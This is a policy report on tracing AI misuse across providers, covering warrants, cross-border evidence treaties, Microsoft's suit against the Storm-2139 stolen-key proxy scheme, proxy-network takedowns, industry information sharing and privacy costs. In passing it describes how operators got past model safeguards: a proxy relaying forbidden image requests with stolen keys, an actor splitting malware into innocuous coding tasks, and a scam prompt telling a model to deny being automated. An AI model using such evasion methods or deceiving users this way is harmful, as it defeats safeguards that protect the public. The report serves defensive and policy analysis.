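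The totals also leave out most national security demands. American agencies can demand basic identity information with a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval, and can seek more under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Anthropic reported "0-99" such demands for 2024. Companies publish these figures in wide ranges and after a delay, so readers can't tell how often agencies use these powers against operations like the espionage cases in the threat reports.

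### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Private companies can't use warrants, and the Act limits what they can get by suing. *Privacy*, a legal guide from the digital rights group EFF, cites a California decision holding that a civil subpoena can't force a provider to disclose the contents of communications. A plaintiff can still seek account details, and can ask a judge to shut down the infrastructure an operation depends on. Microsoft has done this for years against malware, starting from the domains and IP addresses criminals use to control infected machines.

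In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that customers' API keys were being used to generate images that its rules forbid. The keys had been stolen, some from companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They gave access to Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Microsoft calls the group behind the scheme Storm-2139.

According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the group's customers used a program called de3u, which sent their requests to a proxy server the group had set up. The proxy attached a stolen key and passed the request to Microsoft through Cloudflare's network. It then saved the image on a server in Amazon's cloud and logged the prompt. Some members ran versions that used other companies' models, and one had what looked like stolen Google keys. Microsoft said the scheme had produced thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual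 sexual images of celebrities.

This account chain passed through at least three large American companies, so the evidence was scattered. Microsoft was in an unusually good position because it was the host, the seller of the model and a victim. It could read the prompts in its own logs without asking a court. Azure OpenAI normally stores prompts for up to 30 days, so an outsider asking in September would have found most of those from July gone.

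On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed "John Does" in federal court in Virginia. American courts allow suits against unnamed defendants so that the plaintiff can use the case to identify them. Microsoft argued that the court had jurisdiction partly because the companies that run .org and .net are based in Virginia and the Amazon server that received the images was also there. The judge let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The filings became public on 10 January 2025.

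The group reacted quickly. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes members guessing at the John Does' identities on channels that Microsoft was monitoring. Some posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members. One email listed nicknames, a site that sold Azure keys and a proxy with more than 3,500 users. By making members nervous, Microsoft gained informants that a subpoena could not have produced.

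On 27 February 2025, Microsoft filed a proposed new complaint with the legal names of four people it knew as Fiz, Drago, cg-dot and Asakuri. It placed them in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois, while keeping the right to bring them again. The remaining John Does included an Austrian resident linked to one of the group's sites and seven customers. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign police.

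Microsoft credited the names to "investigation and discovery" but didn't say which records they came from. The evidence it published about Fiz was fairly weak: a LinkedIn profile with no posts or followers, and forum messages in which anonymous users pointed to a profile under the same first name. Microsoft may well have had better evidence from other companies, but on the public record the identifications remain allegations.

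The case seems to have gone no further in public. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations that runs to June 2026, mentions the seizure of domains but no judgment, settlement or arrest. It does give such results for other cases, including arrests in Nigeria over the phishing service RaccoonO365 and prison sentences in Egypt over a seller of phishing kits. A court in Virginia can take away a .net domain within days, but it has little power over a defendant in Iran who never appears.

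### Google's action against IPIDEA

In January 2026, Google took legal action to remove dozens of domains that IPIDEA, a residential proxy network, used to control devices and carry traffic, according to The Hacker News (2026). IPIDEA, which advertised more than 6.1 million IP addresses, updated daily, was the kind of network that hid Alibaba's account pool. Google's *Here's how we disrupted a massive, malicious proxy network* (2026) adds that the company took IPIDEA "to court" to stop it marketing its service, and warned Android users whose apps contained IPIDEA's code.

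Google hasn't said whether it obtained IPIDEA's customer records, which would matter most for tracing. Removing the domains made the network harder to use but didn't identify its users. Google's announcements don't mention a judgment either.

The effect on the market was also limited. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that proxy operators who lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors and become resellers. An investigator who traces an attack to one of these brands may therefore find that a second company supplied the connection and a third dealt with the customer. In July, Google acted against another network, NetNut, together with the FBI and the network company Lumen. Google had seen 316 groups of attackers using suspected NetNut connections in one week in June. This time it described disabling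 accounts and sharing technical evidence, but did not mention a lawsuit.

### Requests to other countries

When a record is held abroad, prosecutors traditionally request it under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The prosecutor sends the request to the national justice ministry, which passes it to the other country's ministry. That ministry finds a local prosecutor, who asks a local judge for an order. The answer returns the same way. An American presidential review group estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Several newer arrangements are meant to shorten or avoid this process.

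| Route | What it offers | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance treaty | Records that the other country's courts can order | Usually none | In use for decades |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Orders sent directly to companies in the partner country | Depends on the order | In force with the UK since October 2022 and Australia since January 2024 |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Orders sent directly to a company's representative in another EU country | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Applies from 18 August 2026, except in Denmark |
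| Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Direct requests to foreign registrars and providers for customer details; faster help with traffic data | About 30 days for customer details from a provider | Open for signature since May 2022; needs five ratifications and was still short of them in mid-2025 |
| UN cybercrime convention | Preservation of data and help with electronic evidence of serious crimes | None fixed | Opened for signature in October 2025; takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification |

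The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, made clear that an American warrant reaches data that a company under American jurisdiction stores abroad. It also let the government sign agreements that allow a trusted country's police to send their own orders directly to American companies. Without such an agreement, the Stored Communications Act generally bars a provider from giving content to a foreign government, even if that government's courts order it to. Pervaiz (2026) notes that the Stored Communications Act's two old categories of company also shape the CLOUD Act, so the uncertainty about chatbots affects foreign police as well. The US Justice Department told Congress that Britain had made over 20,000 requests under its agreement by October 2024, chiefly for live interception, while the United States had made 63.

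OpenAI serves most users through an American company, but those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish one. OpenAI tells police from outside Ireland to reach the Irish company through government channels, although the company may sometimes answer a foreign order directly. The e-Evidence Regulation should make getting data much faster for a French prosecutor, for example, if it covers chatbots. It clearly covers registrars and cloud hosts. It also covers services that let users communicate with each other or that have storing users' data as a defining feature, but a chatbot provider could dispute both descriptions. It excludes financial services, so it doesn't help with banks or card issuers.

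The regulation can also conflict with American law. If the Irish company's American parent holds the prompts, American law may forbid the disclosure that the European order requires. A European judge can then review the conflict, which takes time. Since 2019, the EU and the United States have discussed an agreement to remove the problem.

None of the faster routes helps much with China, where many of the proxy services in the threat reports operate. China hasn't joined the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, and has no CLOUD Act agreement. It has had a legal assistance agreement with the United States since 2001, and it signed the UN convention, which the United States did not sign at the opening ceremony. But a state can refuse requests that it thinks would harm its security or sovereignty. To investigate an operation like GTG-14022, which wrote briefings on dissidents for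 Chinese officials, investigators would have to send the request to the government they suspect of being the customer.

### A trail through four companies

The delays matter because records expire while investigators wait. The following example is invented, though the retention periods are within the usual ranges.

An operator rents a server in Japan and pays with a card from an American payment company. The operator's agent sends requests from that server to a small proxy service, which uses a server in Germany. The proxy uses its own account to pass the requests to an American model provider. On day 0, the agent steals files from an American company.

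The model provider keeps prompts for 30 days and account details for much longer. The German host keeps connection logs for 90 days. The Japanese host keeps login records for 180 days and billing details for years, and the payment company keeps its records for five years. Police need 20 days to prepare a warrant, American companies answer one in 15 days, and a treaty request takes 300 days.

The victim calls the police on day 20, after finding an API key that the agent left behind. The warrant reaches the model provider on day 40, ten days after the provider deleted the prompts. On day 55 the police learn that the account is under a false name and connects from an address in Germany, so they send a treaty request. On day 355 the German host names its customer, a shell company that resells AI access. The host's only record of the Japanese address was a connection log that expired on day 90.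 The payment company will keep the cardholder's details for years, but nobody knows to ask for them.

Preservation requests change the result. On day 20 the police ask the model provider to keep the account's records, which saves the prompts. When they get the German address on day 55, they send the treaty request and also ask for urgent preservation through the 24-hour contact network run by Budapest Convention members. Germany preserves the log by day 57. Under the convention, if a country finds while preserving data that a provider in another country carried the communication, it should quickly disclose enough traffic data to identify that provider. The police therefore learn of the Japanese server by day 67 and can ask Japan to preserve and produce the server's records.

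| Record | Deleted on | Without preservation | With preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts at the model provider, US | Day 30 | Lost | Frozen on day 20, received on day 55 |
| Connection log at the host, Germany | Day 90 | Lost; only the customer's name arrives, on day 355 | Frozen by day 57, received on day 355 |
| Log-in and billing records at the host, Japan | Day 180 for log-ins; years for billing | Never requested | Frozen by day 69, received on day 367 |
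| Cardholder's details at the payment company, US | After five years | Never requested | Subpoena sent on day 367, answered on day 382 |

Preservation also saves time, because the German and Japanese requests can run side by side. Sending the requests one after the other would have taken until day 670, even if every log had lasted. Under the convention, a country preserves data for at least 60 days, and once the formal request arrives, it keeps the data until it decides.

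If the victim had called on day 60, the police would have learned of the German address on day 95, five days after the log expired. They could gain some time by sending a subpoena for the account's connection addresses before applying for the warrant, since a subpoena needs no judge. If French police were investigating, they could use an e-Evidence order to get the German host's answer in about ten days, before the log expired, but they would still need Japan's help through the slower route. The German log might also list dozens of addresses using the proxy at the relevant moment, and police would have to compare the times of many requests to find the right one.

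A preservation request can't recover logs that a host never kept, and only a government body can send a binding one under section 2703(f). A model provider that notices the attack on day 2, weeks before the victim does, can keep its own records and warn the German host, but it can't require the host to save anything.

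## What do companies share voluntarily?

Even without legal powers, companies warn each other about attacks, fraud and propaganda, publish indicators, and belong to organisations that pass information between members. Nearly all of this is optional. How much of an operation's trail can be pieced together through voluntary sharing depends on what the law lets a company disclose and whether the company benefits from disclosing it.

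### Tips and published indicators

Much of the sharing that the threat reports mention is informal, with one company's investigators contacting another's. OpenAI did this when it investigated the Kenyan operation, and Anthropic contacted the labs whose models the dating-app studio used. In its weapons cases, Anthropic says it passed on findings when the people involved were also working on other platforms. It hasn't said which companies it told, or in how many of the six cases it did so. Companies don't publish how many tips they send or what the recipients do with them, so outsiders can't judge how well the sharing works.

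A company sharing information also has to know whom to tell. In the Bangladeshi fake-news case, Anthropic thought the image prompts had gone to another company's model but couldn't identify that company.

Outside researchers sometimes know things that a provider couldn't learn from its logs. The best example is GTG-04001, the propaganda account in the Central African Republic. According to Anthropic, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station, and told it to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories. The user also had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and Russia, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. Most of the content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist.

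All Eyes on Wagner, a project of the investigative group INPACT, had already investigated the same network and reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017. Its tip prompted Anthropic to investigate, and its reporting confirmed who the people in the network were. Anthropic then linked the user to Politology, a Wagner influence unit that it believes came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023.

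Reporters can find out who pays for a radio station, but they can't read the contracts and forged ministry documents that its manager drafts with a chatbot. Reporting and chat records therefore complement each other, but they aren't fully independent here because Anthropic probably began its search knowing whom the researchers suspected.

Published indicators can reach companies that investigators would not think to contact. For the French agency's fake news sites, Anthropic published the shared deployment identifier and a sample of the 70 outlets, and says the full list of domains and accounts is available separately. A registrar or social network can search its own records for these indicators without asking anyone. The operator can also read the published indicators and replace them.

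Publication also tends to come late. The agency registered its domains in mid-2025, and the indicators appeared in September 2026. By then, a host that keeps traffic logs for 90 days would have deleted its logs from the launch. Published lists are more useful for searching records that companies keep for years, such as registration and billing details.

### What the law lets a provider disclose unasked

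The Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose voluntarily as well as what police can demand. In both cases, it treats the contents of communications more strictly than other records. The table assumes that the Act covers AI chats.

| Record | To another company | To police or another government body |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, payment details, logs of requests | Allowed | Allowed with the customer's consent, in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, or where necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property |
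| Prompts and outputs | Allowed with the user's consent, or where necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property | Allowed for the same reasons as account details, and also to police when the provider came across evidence of a crime inadvertently |

Separate rules cover child sexual abuse material, which American providers must report to a national clearing house. For everything else, the table shows that this Act, oddly, lets a provider give a competitor a customer's name and IP addresses for any reason, but requires a specific reason for giving the same details to the police. Contracts and privacy laws may still forbid the disclosure.

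The best evidence for tracing misuse is often in the prompts. In the invented example of two linked accounts, a private system prompt was 120 times stronger evidence than a shared proxy address, but a provider can freely share only the address. Summarizing the prompt doesn't avoid this restriction, because federal law defines a communication's contents as anything about its "substance, purport, or meaning."

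Providers nevertheless describe and quote users' requests in their public threat reports. They don't explain their justification there, but they may be treating users' acceptance of their terms as consent, or relying on the need to protect their own services. The need to protect their own services is a weaker justification for a private tip meant mainly to help another company.

### The Frontier Model Forum

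The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced AI models. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the Forum worked with members' experts and lawyers for a year to settle what the agreement would cover. The Forum had already tried a looser arrangement, alerting researchers at the other firms to lessons from members' publications, including OpenAI's threat reports.

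The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the members sharing under the agreement. Three of these companies also run large clouds, so they hold hosting records for many customers. Members can share only information that falls into one of three categories.

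| Category | What it covers | A published case that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Ways of defeating a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and poisoned training data | The Iranian actor who got past refusals by splitting malware into ordinary web-development tasks |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to advanced models or to manipulate them, including the likely attackers and technical indicators | GTG-50020's attacks on thirty AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model |
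| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking | Evidence of how much Claude contributed to the virology research it was helping with |

The agreement also restricts what a recipient may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, a recipient can use another firm's jailbreak to train its own model to resist it, or add the jailbreak to a test. The use closest to tracing is threat detection, which includes building profiles of attackers. The published list doesn't include passing information to a registrar, a bank or the police, so a recipient following a lead outside the group would probably have to ask the sender first.

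The Forum defends this narrow scope on practical grounds. It wants to connect the teams who can fix a given problem, and it warns that companies will stop sharing if they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or helping their competitors. It also warns that companies will rationally share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report incidents to the government. These concerns are reasonable, but they come from the members, who have an obvious interest in keeping the scheme voluntary.

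In its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum said that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop test data and guidance for prompts about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad purposes. It planned a trial with AI companies outside its membership.

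None of these documents reports how many items members have shared or whether a shared item ever led to a banned account. The examples are mostly about making models harder to fool, and they don't show that the scheme has helped anyone trace an operator. It may not have, or members may prefer to keep such cases quiet.

In April 2026, the Forum took on work closer to tracing. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (FDD, 2026), a brief from a Washington national security think tank, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned to share information through the Forum about illicit distillation by Chinese-linked groups, and to detect and publicly report it together. Distillation suits this kind of cooperation because a distiller may hold accounts at all three companies, and each of them is a victim.

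### Does the agreement cover an ordinary scam?

The Forum's "threats" category concerns unauthorised access and manipulation. The studio behind the fake dating apps deceived thousands of people without trying to break into a model, but it had got around Anthropic's ban on use from China, so its access was arguably unauthorised. That would bring the case under the agreement because of where the studio was, regardless of what it did to its users. A studio in Texas that ran the same apps through paid accounts in its own name would have had authorised access until Anthropic banned it.

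The agreement seems not to cover a scam run through ordinary paid accounts. The Forum describes it as "narrowly scoped" and aimed at key risks to national security and public safety, and romance fraud doesn't seem to fit that description. The system prompt telling Claude to deny being automated could be considered a form of manipulation, but most misuse involves instructing a model to do something it shouldn't, so the category would then have almost no limits.

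Members can still warn each other about scams, as Anthropic did, but without the agreement's rules on confidentiality and use, each warning presumably needs its own legal check. Members may therefore never send some warnings that would take little effort under a standing agreement.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

American companies have stronger protection when they share evidence of attacks on computer systems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them exchange "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the federal government, and it overrides other laws that would forbid this. If a prompt counts as an indicator, a provider could probably share it even though the Stored Communications Act would otherwise protect it.

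The legal term covers more than the addresses and file hashes investigators usually mean by it. It includes any information needed to describe or identify scanning for weak points, a way to bypass a security control, a trick that gets a legitimate user to let an attacker in, or the servers that control infected machines. It also includes descriptions of the harm an attack caused.

*The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that companies that follow the Act's rules are protected from lawsuits over the sharing itself and from antitrust liability, and that the public can't use disclosure laws to obtain what they shared. The Act still doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of prices or customer lists.

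In return, companies must remove any information they know to be personal that isn't directly related to the threat. If a log shows an attacker's email address and the names of 300 victims, the company can usually share the address but should remove the names. Recent reviews by government inspectors found no personal information shared in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service.

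The government also runs a programme called Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends indicators straight to members' security systems. Most indicators come from government agencies, but companies can contribute their own.

#### What the 2015 Act leaves out

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information on it. The definition excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. A scammer who persuades someone to buy coins in a dating app hasn't attacked a computer system.

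The table applies the published wording of the 2015 Act and the Forum agreement to the cases. No court has ruled on any of these, so the answers are only probable readings.

| Case | Forum agreement | 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with stolen API keys (GTG-50029) | Covered, as unauthorised access | Covered |
| Distillation through fraudulent accounts | Covered, to judge by the April 2026 plan | Arguable |
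| Platform that hid virologists' requests | Probably covered, because of the biological risk | Doubtful |
| Dating apps run through proxy services | Arguable, because of the unauthorised access | Probably not covered |
| The same apps run through the studio's own paid accounts | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Fake news sites (GTG-54002) | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

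Distillation is a hard case because the distiller receives answers the service is meant to give, so it isn't obvious whose confidentiality the distiller has breached. But the fraudulent accounts get past controls on who may use the service. The exclusion for consumer terms may not protect a distiller either, since API customers usually accept business terms.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange information about attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said there was a good argument that the law's existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but that the law would "absolutely" benefit from adding distillation.

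#### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress passed the Act for ten years, so its protections ended on 30 September 2025. Short extensions have since restored them, but they lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to government guidance cited in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A funding bill in September extended them to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

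Companies can still share information during a gap, but without the Act's protection. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies may become less willing to share with the government and with each other, and that the market for outside security services could collapse. Daniel, who sees the exchanges directly, had noticed little change by October, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged companies from starting to share. That would be hard to detect because those companies would not appear there. Two gaps totalling about six weeks are weak evidence of what a permanent expiry would do.

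The best chance of a long renewal is the annual defence bill. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Democrats opposed it mainly because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked that chamber's version the week before. The House also arranged to attach a voting bill that Senate Republican leaders say they can't pass.

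The House version would extend the 2015 Act for ten years, but the Senate version wouldn't (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long extension without a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the ten-year extension. Bureaucracy Times still described a standoff on 23 November, so another short extension or a third lapse looked at least as likely as a long renewal.

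### What other industries do

Other industries share information that would be useful for tracing AI misuse, under rules that AI developers don't have. Three schemes are worth comparing with the Forum. The figures come from the organisers, and the number of banks is approximate.

| Scheme | Who takes part | What they share | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern, which the Tech Coalition started in 2023 | About two dozen technology companies, with some payment firms | Signs of child sexual abuse online, such as email addresses, usernames and web addresses | Nearly 300,000 new signals in 2024, and action against more than 100,000 accounts |
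| Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act | US banks and other financial institutions that register with the Treasury | Names, accounts and transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorism | Roughly 7,000 registered institutions around 2020 |
| Global Signal Exchange, which began in 2024 | Google, anti-scam groups and a growing list of other companies | Web addresses and other signs of scams | Google alone gave more than 100,000 addresses of bad merchants in the pilot; the exchange later reported hundreds of millions of signals |

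#### Lantern

In a Lantern pilot, the file host Mega shared web addresses that it had removed, and Meta used them to find and take down more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts. Signals shared through Lantern are leads, not proof, so each company investigates under its own rules and decides for itself what to do.

Lantern's members also report what happened after they shared information, and the Tech Coalition publishes the totals. The Frontier Model Forum publishes nothing comparable. Lantern has one advantage that AI developers can't copy. Child abuse is illegal almost everywhere and companies rarely disagree about whether to stop it, but they might well disagree about a virology grant or a political news site.

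#### Section 314(b)

Banks can go further than Lantern's members because they can name customers. Suppose a romance scam victim pays an account at one bank, and the money goes straight to an account at another. The first bank can ask the second who owns the second account. If both banks have registered and suspect money laundering, the second can answer, and its customer can't successfully sue it for doing so. The Treasury interprets the rule to cover suspected fraud when someone may be laundering the proceeds. Banks still can't tell each other about suspicious activity reports they have filed with the government.

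Model providers aren't financial institutions, so they don't have the legal protection that banks and payment processors have when they share information with each other. In the dating-app case, the processors and banks could in principle have followed the payouts from one account to the next without a court order. Anthropic had the conversations that led to the payments, but it couldn't have joined that exchange. It could have given the banks a tip, but without that protection.

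#### The Global Signal Exchange

The Global Signal Exchange is the closest of the three to what the dating-app case needed. Google founded it with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation to pool evidence about scams. A company can add a domain for others to check without knowing which firm holds the missing record.

Someone could have entered the dating studio's three domains in the exchange, and payment companies might then have found them in their merchants' files. Anthropic doesn't mention the exchange in its account of the case. A pool this size also contains many addresses that lead nowhere. Few of its signals show who is behind a site, so an entry is more likely to get the site blocked than to identify its owner.

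### The planned centre for AI companies

Many American industries share security information through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. Members send reports to a central staff, who check them, remove details that would identify the sender and pass the rest on. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It could include government agencies and many companies that don't belong to the Forum.

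In February 2026, a senior official at CISA, the department's cyber defence agency, said there was no timeline for setting it up, according to FDD. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was already sending fewer alerts because it had less money and fewer staff. Companies therefore have to rely on the Forum and informal contacts for now. FDD wants Congress to amend the 2015 Act so that it clearly covers AI companies.

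In November, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, included long-term legal protection for information sharing in its policy options. Experts it consulted said that uncertainty about liability was a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. Without that protection, companies might not share much with an AI centre.

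### Is antitrust law a real obstacle?

Antitrust law limits what the largest model providers may agree on, because they compete with each other. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to refuse the same customers, a court might call it a boycott. Resellers are the customers most likely to complain, because many of them undercut the providers' prices. A reseller with both honest and dishonest customers could argue that the providers had used security as a pretext to shut down a cheaper rival.

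The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law. FDD points out that this assurance doesn't cover information that reveals business details or affects prices, and thinks the gap has made AI companies cautious about sharing. Evidence of distillation can include how much each account bought and what it paid, as well as data about many users.

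There are also good reasons to worry less about antitrust. Sharing an IP address or a jailbreak doesn't disclose prices. Forum members have exchanged information for more than a year under rules their lawyers helped write, and the 2015 Act, while in force, removes the antitrust risk of sharing indicators of hacking. Lantern's members, several of whom compete for the same users, avoid the boycott problem by sharing evidence and letting each company decide whom to ban.

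Antitrust law is probably a small obstacle to sharing technical evidence, which is mostly what tracing needs, and a larger one to any agreement about whom to serve. If companies are still reluctant to share details of accounts involved in a scam, privacy law and the fear of accusing the wrong customer are likely to matter more than antitrust law.

### Who pays for sharing?

When a company spends time preparing a tip, most of the benefit goes to other companies. As an invented example, suppose six companies each find one operator a month who also uses the other five. Preparing a tip takes ten hours, including a lawyer's check, and saves each recipient four hours of investigation. If all six share, each spends ten hours a month and saves twenty.

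Suppose six companies share information about misuse, and each spends ten hours on sharing and saves four hours from each other company that shares. A company that stops sharing but keeps receiving saves twenty hours and spends none. If three companies do this, each of the remaining three spends ten hours to save eight and would do better to stop too. All six then lose the benefit, although each saved a net ten hours when everyone shared.

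| Companies that share | Net gain for each one that shares | Net gain for each one that only receives |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 hours | – |
| 5 | 6 hours | 20 hours |
| 4 | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | −2 hours | 12 hours |

Real companies may behave better than this. The Forum has few members and they deal with each other constantly, so they would notice a member that received information without sharing any, and could exclude it. A company that shares information may also benefit if the recipient finds more of the operator's accounts and reports back. Providers already publish detailed threat reports that competitors can read for free, which suggests that they value reputation or public duty.

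The financial problem may be worse for the company that receives the tip, because acting on it means investigating at its own expense and possibly banning a paying customer. In the case of the virologists' platform, each refusal by Claude could have sent business to a competitor, which would have had to give up that business if it took Anthropic's warning seriously.

Limiting the scheme to members who contribute reduces free-riding, but it leaves out the companies that banned operators are most likely to turn to next. A small provider with weak safeguards may never hear about an operator whom all six members have banned.

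## What does tracing cost in privacy?

Small providers could stop more misuse if they received every warning about a banned operator, but they would also receive details about innocent people. An investigator following one operator may have to read messages from a proxy service's other customers, or files that a hacker stole from a company the investigator has never dealt with.

### Who gets exposed

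Automated filters check most people's prompts at the large model providers, and an employee may read the ones they flag. If an operator is using a stolen API key, the employee may also have to read the owner's confidential work to tell their requests apart. Someone who uses the same VPN or proxy service as an operator can lose an account because of the shared address. Some of the people affected have never used the model. GTG-50029 stole the records of party members and donors, and any records that its AI tools opened would also have reached Anthropic.

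The largest published example comes from the distillation campaigns. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had passed their own users' conversations to Claude. DeepSeek showed some users Claude's answers as its own, and it picked out people using coding programs such as Claude Code and OpenCode. These users had chosen a different company's model, and most had no way of knowing that Anthropic was receiving their files.

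The Kimi user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally, and supplied surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a state-owned company revealed live credentials belonging to several large Chinese firms. An IT worker using DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. The conversations that Xiaomi replayed contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Many had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, though Anthropic found no sign that Americans' data was exposed.

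Anthropic said that the three companies had probably broken privacy laws and their own terms of service. The companies were responsible for the transfer, and their users learned of it only because Anthropic examined the conversations and published its findings. But Anthropic's investigators read some of the conversations closely enough to describe individual users. Its report doesn't mention how long Anthropic will keep the material or any warning to the owners of the exposed credentials.

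### How many alarms are false?

Malicious accounts are rare, so even an accurate test will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are malicious. A test that catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones would flag 9,000 malicious accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones. These figures are invented, but a 0.1% false positive rate is much better than Brown and colleagues achieved with their experimental monitor.

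- True alarms: 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000
- False alarms: 99,990,000 × 0.001 = 99,990
- Share of alarms that are right: 9,000 ÷ 108,990 = about 8%

If the provider bans everyone the test flags, it bans 11 innocent people for each malicious one. If employees read the flagged accounts' conversations first, they can correct most of the mistakes, but they have to read the conversations of about 100,000 innocent people.

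If a second test of the same quality made mistakes independently of the first, it would catch 8,100 of the 9,000 malicious accounts the first test flagged and wrongly flag about 100 of the 99,990 innocent ones. About 99% of the accounts flagged by both tests would then be malicious, but the provider would miss 1,900 malicious accounts instead of 1,000.

Matches at two companies that use the same shared list don't independently confirm each other. Suppose a journalist connects through a VPN server that a phishing gang has also used, and the server's address is on the list. The journalist will match at both companies for the same reason, so the second match adds no evidence. If the second company bans the journalist and reports the ban, the first may mistake this for confirmation.

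| How the provider checks accounts | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| Two independent tests | 8,100 | about 100 | 99% |
| Two tests, where the second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms | 8,100 | about 20,000 | 29% |
| The same list, checked by two companies | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because two tests may use different data but both treat a VPN, a new account or a foreign phone number as suspicious.

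Sharing an internet address is also common. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported on a Stanford study in which 44% of addresses sent requests from at least two kinds of browser or other software. Some of those addresses would belong to one person with a phone and a laptop, so the figure doesn't show how many strangers share an address, but investigators can't assume that each address belongs to one person.

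### Why hashing doesn't hide an address

Companies sometimes propose exchanging hashes instead of raw data. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length code, and nobody can run it backwards. The same address always gives the same code, so two companies could compare codes without showing each other their customers' addresses.

Hashing does little to hide an address in IPv4, the older and still very common version of the internet's addressing system. IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a good graphics card can compute more than ten billion hashes a second with a common function. It can therefore hash every address in under a second and find the one that produces a given code. Cook (2021), a data privacy consultant, makes the same point about nine-digit US social security numbers. IPv6, the newer system, has far too many addresses to try them all, but an investigator can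 still test the ones they suspect.

Email addresses are harder to list, but people can guess most of them. In the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Reardon, Egelman and colleagues report obtaining 6 million hashed email addresses from data brokers and re-identifying 97% of them with password-cracking techniques. Trying addresses leaked in data breaches was enough to re-identify 88%.

A company can defeat this kind of guessing by adding a secret string to each address before hashing it. *Problematic IP address fields*, a thread on the forum for the Discourse discussion software, suggests replacing the secret every month and deleting the old one, so that a site could match accounts within a month but not recover addresses later. This protects a company's own logs quite well. But two companies that want to compare hashed addresses have to use the same secret, which lets each recover the other's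 addresses.

Encrypting the IP addresses in logs works well when a company hands its logs to an outside analyst, but less well when two companies each want to find out what the other knows. *IPCrypt* (Denis, 2025) describes several methods. One always gives the same result for the same address, so an analyst without the key can count repeat visits. Another gives a different result each time, which hides repeat visits too.

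### Private set intersection, step by step

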